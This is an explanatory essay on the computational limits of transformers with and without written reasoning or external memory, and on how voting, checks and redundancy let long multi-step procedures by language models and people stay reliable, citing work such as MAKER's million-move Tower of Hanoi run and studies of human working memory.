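Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey this work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and explain that circuits are a good match because they also compute in parallel layers. The most important class of problems here is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and the number of layers stays fixed. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from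 their earlier proof that a transformer without written reasoning can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its parameters.

A puzzle with five cups probably lies outside TC⁰. The cups stand in a row, and the question gives a list of instructions for rearranging them:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and third cups | C B A D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E C B A D |
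| Swap the second and fifth cups | E D B A C |

Each instruction is simple, and a patient person with real cups could follow ten thousand of them. But the order of the instructions matters. Doing the second before the first would give B A E C D instead of E C B A D, so counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough to work out the final arrangement.

Any two neighbouring instructions amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can merge the whole list in pairs and keep merging the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. A model with enough layers could therefore solve every list up to some length, but longer lists need more layers, and a model's number of layers is fixed.

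Nobody has found a way to solve lists of every length with a fixed number of layers, and most theorists believe that there isn't one, though they haven't proved it. Formally, they assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that includes the cup puzzle and lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If that assumption is false, a transformer might be able to solve the puzzle at once.

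Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid the assumption in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by using a stricter model of a transformer, in which numbers have the same small number of digits however long the input is. They prove that such a transformer can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can solve. Mathematicians have proved that those circuits can't solve the cup puzzle.

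All these results are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. They also don't apply to every task that looks sequential. A person might check whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s by keeping a running tally, but the order of the digits makes no difference, so a network can count the 1s all at once. Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough to learn this task at the lengths they tried.

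Multiplication is in TC⁰ too. The school method is sequential, but circuits can multiply numbers of any length by a more parallel method. So the theory doesn't explain why a model gets 4,738 × 6,295 wrong when it answers at once. More likely, the model has not learned a working parallel method in training.

### Writing the steps down

With written reasoning, a model can write out the new row of cups after each instruction. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the current instruction, and a few layers are enough to compute it. Ten thousand instructions take ten thousand of these small updates, so the number of layers no longer limits how many instructions the model can follow.

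Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to combine rearrangements, as in the cup puzzle, and to do two other tasks that theorists believe are sequential: squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a circuit. When the transformers wrote out their steps, they needed only a few layers to succeed. Otherwise, they needed many layers or failed completely.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the benefit depends on the amount of writing:

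| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | Little or nothing more |
| About n | The cup puzzle, and any other task that means reading the input once while remembering a fixed amount |
| About n² | Tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

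They didn't find any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

To prove the last row, they show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the symbol the machine writes, the direction it moves and its new state. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out from its own text what the scanned square contains. It adds up the moves so far to find the machine's position, then looks up the last token that recorded a symbol at that position. To justify the word "exactly", they must also prove the other direction, which is easier. An ordinary computer can run a transformer for a polynomial number of tokens in polynomial time, so the transformer can solve only problems that the computer can also solve in polynomial time.

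Li and colleagues prove a similar result with a different method. Each token records the output of one gate in a circuit, so T tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates.

Written reasoning therefore extends what transformers can solve from a small class of problems to all those on the polynomial side of Aaronson's line between polynomial and exponential growth. But Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of tokens is probably impractical, since a question of 1,000 tokens would need a billion tokens of reasoning if the number of steps were n³.

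The proofs also give the transformer more capacity as the text gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof adds digits to the numbers inside the transformer, while Li and colleagues' keeps the number of digits fixed but lengthens the list of numbers that represents each token. Both assume that the transformer can always see everything it has written, whereas real context windows have a fixed size, such as Kolaitis and Sengupta's example of 256,000 tokens.

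### Adding an external memory

A model with a fixed window has a finite number of possible inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) makes this point and then adds an external memory that serves as the tape.

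He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without further training. Its memory was a dictionary that stored values under names. In each cycle, simple software took an instruction from the dictionary, replaced any names in the instruction with their stored values, and sent it to the model. It then searched the model's output for new values and stored them.

Schuurmans used this system to run a universal machine that has only 15 states and two symbols. He wrote one prompt for each state. The prompt for state A, for example, is an instruction in a kind of code: if the scanned symbol is 1, write 1, move right and stay in state A; otherwise, write 0, move right and enter state B. The model could receive only 29 different prompts, so he tried them all with randomness turned off, and it answered every one correctly. If every possible step is correct, any computation made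 of those steps is also correct, however long.

Schuurmans's result is unusually strong evidence because it concerns a real model with the parameters it already had. But Schuurmans supplied the procedure and the software kept track of the position on the tape, so the model only had to apply an if-then rule and copy out the right result. Even so, he reports that the behaviour was brittle, that some other models failed, and that he couldn't get reliable answers when he phrased the rules as "if, then, else".

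*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) does without the dictionary. The paper calls its model "unaided" only in the sense that it has no separate memory, and there is no limit on how much the model can write. The text works like a queue. The model reads a few tokens at the front, the software removes the first one, and the model's output goes to the back, to be read when it reaches the front.

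In this scheme, a small change in the software makes a large difference. If the model adds one token for each token removed, the queue never gets longer than the question, so the memory is only proportional to the length of the question. If it can add two, the queue can grow, and the system can imitate any Turing machine. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue from cases like this that what a system can compute depends more on how the software manages the text than on the transformer itself. They compare several methods:

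| What the software does with the text | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary when the window fills up | Only what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can compute |
| Removes one token from the front and adds one at the back | What fits in memory proportional to the input |
| Lets the model read and write an unlimited store | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

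A system that relies only on summaries can't check whether two strings are identical, or whether a binary addition is correct, when the inputs can be arbitrarily long. Coding assistants such as Claude Code summarise long conversations, but they can also save files, so this limit doesn't apply to them. A system with only summaries still has a very large fixed memory by everyday standards, because the number of states it can distinguish grows exponentially with the size of its window.

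Cui and colleagues also object to the usual way of stating these results. Many papers claim that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any procedure a Turing machine can. Most of the proofs allow the window or the number of digits to grow with the input, so they describe a series of ever larger transformers rather than a single one that someone could use. A system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model is inside it, so its Turing-completeness is not evidence of what the model can do.

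### One fixed model against a loop of calls

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, study a single transformer of fixed size and precision, the case that Cui and colleagues say matters in practice. They prove that no such transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with written reasoning and an unlimited context window.

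The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1 shows why. To process a token, the transformer gives each earlier token a score, then divides that score by the total of all the scores to get the token's weight. As the sum gets longer, either the scores of the repeated tokens are so small that they round to zero, or their total passes the largest number that the transformer can represent. In the second case the proof treats the total as infinite, so every weight becomes zero. The signals that mark a token's position also repeat after a certain distance, because they have a limited number of digits. So beyond some length, inserting another block of "+ 1"s doesn't change the transformer's final state, and it writes the same reasoning and the same answer for two sums whose correct answers differ.

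With numbers kept to four decimal places, the argument applies only above 100 million matching tokens, so it doesn't explain mistakes in sums of ordinary length.

Unlimited digits would remove the rounding, but Qiao and colleagues find another problem. If someone changes one token in an input of n tokens, other than the last, the transformer's scores for its next token change by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

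where L is the number of layers and C depends on the transformer. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, although changing one digit of a long sum still changes the answer. The transformer therefore can't keep preferring the correct token by any fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether it could succeed with a margin that keeps shrinking.

They then prove that an agent doesn't have these limits. Their agent works in five steps:

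1. The software puts the question into memory.
2. A decision model reads the memory and either chooses what to do next or stops.
3. The software fetches the part of the memory that this step needs, and an execution model works out the result.
4. The software writes the result into memory in place of the old part, and the loop goes back to step 2.
5. Once the decision model stops, the software outputs what the memory contains.

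To imitate a Turing machine, the agent keeps the machine's tape in memory, with a code for the current state next to the scanned square. The software cuts out this code and the symbols on either side of it and gives them to the execution model, which has the machine's entire table of rules built into its parameters. The model returns the new symbol, state and position, and the software pastes them back into memory. Each pass through this loop carries out one step of the machine.

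The tape can grow without limit, but the execution model receives only a short strip of it at a time, so long inputs can't cause the rounding problem. The decision model receives the whole tape, but it only has to detect whether the machine has halted. This setup is much like Turing's person who leaves the desk after every step and relies on a note to continue.

The software in this proof can only search, replace and delete text, and it works the same way whichever machine the agent imitates, so it does not do the computation for the models. The models have to be larger if the table of rules is larger, but not if the input is longer. If the table belongs to a universal machine, one fixed agent can carry out every procedure.

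External memory can also save time, even when it doesn't make any new problem solvable. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (Sung, Hartmann and Zhou, 2026) studies a system that deletes its working after each subproblem and keeps only the answer, then adds external memory to it. One task that benefits is computing the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Finding the 30th number takes 832,039 additions if every earlier number is recomputed whenever it comes up, but only 28 if each number is written down.

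Sung and colleagues experimented with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Memory made the written solutions slightly longer for small problems but shorter for problems with more than seven items, and the difference then grew quickly as the number of items increased. On a shortest-route task whose standard method never repeats work, memory doubled the number of tokens.

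### The loop in practice

Qiao and colleagues also tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, 100 for each of 13 lengths between 1 and 30 operators. A model working alone had to answer in one response, though it could write out its reasoning first. The agent used the same model for decisions and calculations, one operator at a time. For 15/5 + 19/3, the decision model chose the first division, the execution model returned 3, and the software changed the expression in memory to 3 + 19/3. Two more rounds gave 28/3. The software didn't do any arithmetic or check any results.

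At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher than the single model's by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse. The agent needs six calls for an expression with three operators, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong, while the single model can often solve so short a problem in one response. On long expressions, the single model has to keep track of everything that remains, a task the agent's software does perfectly. The agent is more accurate when this help outweighs the risk of error from the extra calls.

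The overall results for GLM4.5-air show both effects:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or badly formatted outputs | 11 | 90 |

The agent made far fewer mathematical errors, but it more often failed because an output was too long or in the wrong format. About half of its mathematical errors came from choosing the wrong operator and half from miscalculating.

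The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single model could write at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent could write 512 in each call, or about 30,000 for an expression with 30 operators and two calls for each. For GLM4.5-air, the limit can't explain most of the difference, since it caused at most 11 of the single model's 352 failures. But all three models are well behind the best of 2026, and a stronger model might not need the loop until the expressions were much longer. Qiao and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept.

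The harness also supplied the method, so the agent's lead is evidence that models can use such a method, but not that they would come up with it.

### What the proofs leave out

Most of the positive results show that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal, Li and colleagues, and Qiao and colleagues all design parameters that make the transformer follow the right steps, but they don't prove that training would find them. Cui and colleagues likewise write that Turing-completeness doesn't settle whether a model can acquire a solution, extend it to new cases or use it robustly. The negative results apply to trained models too, at least for transformers that fit the definitions in the proof, because training can't find parameters that don't exist.

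Training can produce some of these skills when people supply worked examples. Li and colleagues trained transformers on large amounts of synthetic data, and Sung and colleagues trained theirs on solutions that showed every read and write. Even so, when the number of items in the knapsack problem rose from four to ten, accuracy fell by 40% for Sung and colleagues' smallest model and by less than 10% for their larger ones.

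The proofs also assume that every step is correct. Schuurmans could check this for his system because it had only 29 possible prompts, but nobody can test every prompt that an agent might meet in ordinary work. Qiao and colleagues give their agent a perfect table of rules in the proof, so a wrong symbol never gets into its memory. In their experiment, the software saved wrong results just like right ones, and all later steps built on them.

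## When unreliable steps give a reliable result

If one wrong step spoils everything after it, a procedure gives the right result only when every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, about a third of attempts at the four-digit multiplication fail. A procedure of 1,000 steps would succeed only about four times in 100,000, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004.

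*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* rearranges this formula to find the longest task that a reasoner can finish with a given chance of success, s. The answer is ln s / ln p steps. For an even chance, that gives:

| Error rate per step | Longest task with an even chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest manageable task ten times longer, though the gain looks small on a test made of single questions. A 50% chance of getting through a million steps without a mistake still requires an error rate of about one in 1.4 million per step. A person with a pencil won't reach that rate through care alone, so very long procedures need a way to catch errors or outvote them.

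### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each fail with some small probability ε. He lectured on the problem in 1952 and published the work in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

One of his examples is a memory that stores a yes or a no by copying it repeatedly. If each copy has a chance ε of coming out wrong, the chance that the memory is still right after s copies is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is only 57% after 100 copies, and it keeps falling toward 50%. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that information stored in unreliable components decays unless something actively maintains it. A person who recopied their working at every step would have the same problem.

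Von Neumann's simplest remedy was to build three copies of a machine, give them the same data, and add a part that outputs whatever at least two agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each machine is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

But the part that takes the vote can fail too, so the chance of a wrong output is

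ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The whole machine can't be more reliable than the part that counts the votes. If that part fails more than one time in six, repeated voting makes the output no better than chance. If it fails less often than that, the machine's error rate settles slightly above the part's own failure rate. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give an error rate of about 10%.

Another drawback of tripling at every stage is that each further step in a chain triples the number of parts. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

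His better design carries every signal on a bundle of parallel lines. The signal counts as a yes if at least 93% of the lines are on, and as a no if at most 7% are on. Extra parts after each operation push the bundle back towards all on or all off before errors build up. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines gives a wrong or unclear signal about 3% of the time. With 5,000 lines this happens a few times in a million, and with 10,000 a few times in ten billion. The number of parts grows only in proportion to the number of lines, while the error rate falls exponentially.

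He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes could run for eight hours between errors only if every line were replaced by a bundle of 14,000 lines. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time.

These calculations assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann wrote that it would be more realistic to let failures depend on each other and on the state of the machine, but he used the simpler assumption. Whether voting works for language models depends largely on whether their errors are independent.

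### Casting out nines

Repeating a calculation isn't the only way to catch an error in it. Sometimes a check costs much less than a second attempt, and a good example for multiplication is casting out nines. A person adds up the digits of a number, then adds up the digits of the result, until one digit is left:

```
4,738         4 + 7 + 3 + 8 = 22                   2 + 2 = 4
6,295         6 + 2 + 9 + 5 = 22                   2 + 2 = 4
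4 × 4 = 16    1 + 6 = 7

29,825,710    2 + 9 + 8 + 2 + 5 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 34   3 + 4 = 7
```

Both calculations end in 7, so the product passes. The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of nine. A number and the sum of its digits therefore leave the same remainder when divided by nine, and the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of the numbers multiplied.

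The check takes about 18 small operations, compared with 43 for the multiplication. It can also catch an error that repetition can't. For the person who believes that 6 × 8 is 46, the digits of their product reduce to 5 instead of 7. The same check on each row finds the fault. The last row should reduce to 6, since 4 × 6 is 24, but theirs, 28,426,000, reduces to 4.

Casting out nines misses any error that changes the result by a multiple of nine, such as swapping two digits (29,852,710 for 29,825,710), writing a 0 for a 9, or dropping a zero from the end. The rough estimate of 30 million catches the dropped zero, because 2,982,571 is far too small. Two quick checks that miss different errors are therefore much better than either alone.

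If wrong answers were spread evenly over the possible remainders, one in nine would pass the check. Someone who gets the product wrong about one time in three, and starts again whenever the check fails, would then accept a wrong answer about 6% of the time and need about one and a half attempts on average. The error rate would be higher if many of their slips were swapped digits or misplaced zeros, or if they made mistakes in the check itself.

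### Voting on every step

Many steps can't be checked easily, but a reasoner can attempt a step several times and compare the answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) kept asking a language model for the same step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer. A sequence with w wrong votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has w + k right votes, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote for its opposite gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is.

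Every way for the right answer to win pairs up like this with one way for it to lose. The odds in its favour are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and since the voting is certain to end eventually, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. If the model gets 99% of them right on a single attempt, voting gives:

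| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that every step is right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task with 99 times as many steps needs a lead only one vote larger. A lead of five would be enough for 100 million steps. With a required lead of k, about n × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ of the n steps go wrong, so k has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of n to keep the number of errors fixed.

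This works only if the votes come after short stretches of work. A vote on the result of m steps can be right only if all m steps are right. If each step is right with probability p, Meyerson and colleagues' formula shows that voting after every m steps takes 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as much computation as voting after every step. At 99% accuracy per step, voting after every 100 steps takes about 2.7 times as much. Voting after every 1,000 takes about 23,000 times as much, because almost every attempt at 1,000 steps contains an error.

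### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, used this method in a system called MAKER to solve the 20-disc puzzle. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't produce long written reasoning by default. Models of this kind made errors on single moves about as often as larger reasoning models did, and gpt-4.1-mini cost the least of OpenAI's models for the reliability the team wanted.

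Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the discs and a two-part strategy:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disc, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc.

The model wrote some brief working, then the next move and the new position. Software took the vote among the answers and put the winning position into the next prompt. The prompt therefore never grew, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs increased.

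Before the full run, the researchers tested the model on a random sample of 10,000 moves. They used its error rate to calculate that a lead of three would give a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. They ran the sample twice, and no move went wrong both times, which suggested that most of the errors were random.

MAKER also discarded suspect answers instead of trying to repair them. The software rejected any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any position that didn't contain each of the 20 discs exactly once. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model treated disc 2 as free to move even though disc 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been exactly one, and it went back and forth until it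 ran out of tokens.

Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce repeated errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. They were both wrong on many more when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers instead removed some of these cases.

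MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took more than three million calls, and the first three votes were enough for the great majority of moves. One move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model read one peg's list of discs from the wrong end, so it took disc 14 for the top disc instead of disc 2. It then moved disc 13 to that peg, but added it to the front of the list in one answer and to the back in another. Votes counted together only if both the move and the new position matched, so the same misreading was split between two candidates, which may have helped the right answer win.

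Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into single moves, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. MAKER is therefore good evidence that a model with an error rate of about one in 1,000 can carry out a procedure a thousand times longer than that rate would normally allow, but not that the model could have organised the work itself. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also have solved the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a language model could do so many steps in a row.

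In a preliminary experiment, the model did more of the planning. In some calls it proposed ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, and in others it voted on the proposals. The process then repeated on the smaller problems. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit by five-digit multiplication in the test right, and 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication is an easy case, because its standard method already consists of small steps and the model was probably trained on many descriptions of it.

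### When the same step keeps going wrong

Voting selects the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If the model gets a step right with probability 0.4 and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the formula gives the right answer a 0.23 chance of winning at a lead of three and a 0.02 chance at a lead of ten. More votes make the result worse, and one step like this is enough to ruin a long procedure.

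If the wrong votes are spread over many different answers, the right answer usually wins the vote even when each attempt is only 40% accurate. It only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, which depends on how varied the mistakes are as well as how frequent.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that a few steps in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping fail this test. They took this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi from a study by Apple researchers. Checkers Jumping starts with n red checkers at the left of a row, n blue ones at the right and one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two groups. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 168 with 12 checkers on each side.

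Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy in the prompt, as Meyerson and colleagues had. These are the success rates for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, over 50 runs:

| Method | 11 checkers a side (143 moves) | 12 checkers a side (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% |
| One call per move, voting until one answer leads by three | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move in puzzles of up to 12 discs. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most moves, but above 50% on a few once there were 12 checkers a side. Voting helped a lot with 11 checkers a side, but it usually failed with 12.

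The model usually chose the right move and then copied out the new board incorrectly. On the hardest moves it tended to leave one red checker out of a long row of identical Rs. In the Tower of Hanoi every disc has its own number, so it is harder to leave one out. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers as well, but they didn't test this. If it works, some of these systematic errors come from bad notation, and better notation would remove them with less computation than extra votes.

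The difficult moves also differed between models. A vote among several models might therefore succeed where repeated votes from one model fail, though they didn't test this suggestion either.

What they did test was lookahead, a way to approach a difficult move from an earlier position. For each move, their system LEAD works like this:

1. It asks the model for the next move several times, each time separately. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
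2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before.
3. It discards any sequence from the earlier position that contradicts the move already made.
4. It takes the prediction for the current move from each remaining sequence, and repeats the process until one prediction leads by three votes.

This can help because a model may get a move wrong when it starts from that move but right when it reaches it partway through a sequence. On its hardest move with 15 checkers a side, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

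With 13 checkers a side, LEAD solved the puzzle in 76% of o4-mini's runs. When Pushkin and Abbé removed the lookahead, the success rate fell to 28%. When they kept the lookahead but used only sequences from the current position, the rate fell to zero, so most of the benefit came from combining sequences with different starting points. LEAD did better with 13 checkers a side than with 12, which suggests that a few awkward moves mattered more than the length of the puzzle.

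The extra reliability requires many more tokens. With 12 checkers a side, a solution used about 380,000 tokens with one call per move, 1.3 million with voting and 5.6 million with LEAD.

LEAD also treats a move as difficult only when the first answers disagree, so it accepts a mistake that all of them share. With 17 checkers a side, this happened so often to GPT-5.2 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers from 17 to 70. LEAD then succeeded in 80% of runs, using about 43.5 million tokens per run.

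A check could help with some of these moves, because it can reject a wrong answer even when that answer is the most common one. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, and a check rejects eight out of nine wrong answers. About 86% of the remaining answers are right, and voting until one answer leads by three votes raises this to 99.5%.

Pushkin and Abbé compared LEAD with voting alone, without MAKER's rule for discarding suspect answers, and they think it is unclear how much such a rule would help with systematic errors. It should help with the error they describe most often. MAKER rejected any position with a missing disc, and a similar rule for Checkers Jumping would reject any board with a missing checker, though it would not catch a wrong move that was recorded correctly.

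### Errors in the notes

The formula pⁿ assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests this by having models keep a running total. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's value to the total. They judge each turn by whether the model added correctly to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake isn't counted again.

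All except the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the turns went on. Even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

The length of the text alone might cause this, so the researchers tested the effect of earlier errors separately. They replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. The more errors the researchers added, the less accurate the models became. Larger models largely overcame the problem with long texts, but not the problem with earlier errors. The researchers suggest that this is because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full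 of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Models without written reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns, which is possible here because the next total depends only on the last one. MAKER likewise gave each call only the current position and the previous move.

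Majority voting helped much less than written reasoning. With Gemma3 12B, a vote that used as many tokens as written reasoning was only slightly better than a single answer.

A model's response to its own errors doesn't affect its chance of a perfect run, because it has no errors to respond to until the first one happens. It matters when a task can tolerate a mistake or two, or when someone hopes to fix the mistakes later, because the first mistake makes others more likely. The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of agents doing more realistic work, such as online shopping. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, followed a similar pattern of repeated mistakes. They made these judgements by hand and looked only at failed runs, so the estimates are only a rough guide to how common the problem is.

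### What reliability depends on

A long procedure with unreliable steps can still be reliable, as long as the right answer to each step is the most common one, either from the start or after a check has rejected enough wrong answers. The vote or check has to happen before a result goes into the notes, because later steps will treat the notes as correct. Whatever counts the votes and stores the results must also be far more reliable than the steps themselves. Von Neumann's voting parts failed as often as the others, while MAKER relied on ordinary software, which rarely fails.

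The condition on the right answer must hold at every step, so high average accuracy isn't enough. If 999 steps are perfect and voting gets the remaining one right only 23% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds 23% of the time.

It is also hard to know in advance whether a task meets this condition. Meyerson and colleagues could measure the model's error rate because they already knew the correct answer to every move. When nobody knows the answers, people can still measure how often separate attempts agree. Disagreement is a sign of random errors, but attempts that share a systematic error agree just as correct ones do.

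Voting on the steps also can't correct a mistake in the strategy. The strategy in MAKER's prompt works only for an even number of discs. With 21 discs, the system could have made all 2,097,151 moves exactly as instructed and still finished with the whole stack on the wrong peg.

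## What people have achieved with paper, procedures and checks

Before electronic computers, governments ran offices of people who calculated for a living. Some of these offices produced very accurate work, while other results stayed in print for decades before anyone noticed they were wrong. On a smaller scale, psychologists have compared people who can look something up with people who have to remember it.

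### What paper takes over

In experiments Graham Hitch published in 1978, people heard sums such as 325 + 46 and worked them out in their heads. They made more mistakes the longer they had to remember a digit before using it or writing it down. They forgot both digits of the problem they hadn't reached yet and results they hadn't yet written.

A written copy of the problem reduces these losses. Furst and Hitch (2000) showed this in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory* with 30 students at Lancaster University. The students added pairs of three-digit numbers and wrote the answer from right to left, but could make no other notes. Eighteen saw each problem for four seconds, and the other twelve could see it until they finished. In some trials they also had to repeat the word "the" once a second, which stops people from silently rehearsing numbers.

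| Wrong answers | Sum shown for four seconds | Sum visible throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Adding while repeating a word | 32.4% | 9.3% |

Repeating a word while working out a sum doubled students' errors when the sum disappeared, but had no reliable effect when it stayed in view. Students who could still see the numbers had little to rehearse. Adams and Hitch (1997) found in *Working memory and children's mental addition* that children aged seven to eleven could add longer numbers if the numbers stayed visible.

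Even with the sum in front of them, the Lancaster students got about one in ten wrong. They still had to remember each carry and act on it at the right moment. In a second experiment, the sums stayed visible while students recited alternating letters and days of the week ("D, Friday, E, Saturday"), which takes much more attention than repeating one word. This did make their addition worse. So with a copy of the problem, people have less to remember, but they still have to manage the steps of the calculation. The school method makes that easier by having them write down the carries too.

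### Rules built into objects

Objects can also take over some of the rules. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, gave 18 students in San Diego three versions of a small Tower of Hanoi, with three objects and the sizes reversed, so that larger objects went on top of smaller ones. The rules were always the same:

- Move one object at a time.
- Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
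- Move only the largest object in a place.

In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and the students had to remember all three rules. In another they were rings on poles, where nobody can take a ring from under another ring, so the last rule enforced itself. In the third they were full cups of coffee. A cup couldn't move while another stood on it, and putting a smaller cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee, so the students had to remember only the first rule. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, an earlier account of this work, gives the averages:

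| Version | Rules to remember | Time | Moves (minimum 7) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 seconds | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings | 2 | 83.0 seconds | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee | 1 | 53.9 seconds | 11.4 | 0.22 |

With so few students, the gap between rings and coffee could be chance, but the gap between oranges and coffee probably isn't. All the errors broke rules that the students had to remember, rather than rules built into the objects.

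Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons for the improvement. People could check a move by looking instead of thinking, which left more working memory for planning. The coffee cups also seem to have made a good strategy easier to see. In 16 of the 18 coffee games, the student got the smallest cup into its final place first, which leaves only three more moves, compared with 11 of the 18 games with oranges. If that difference is real, a good layout can help people find a method as well as carry one out.

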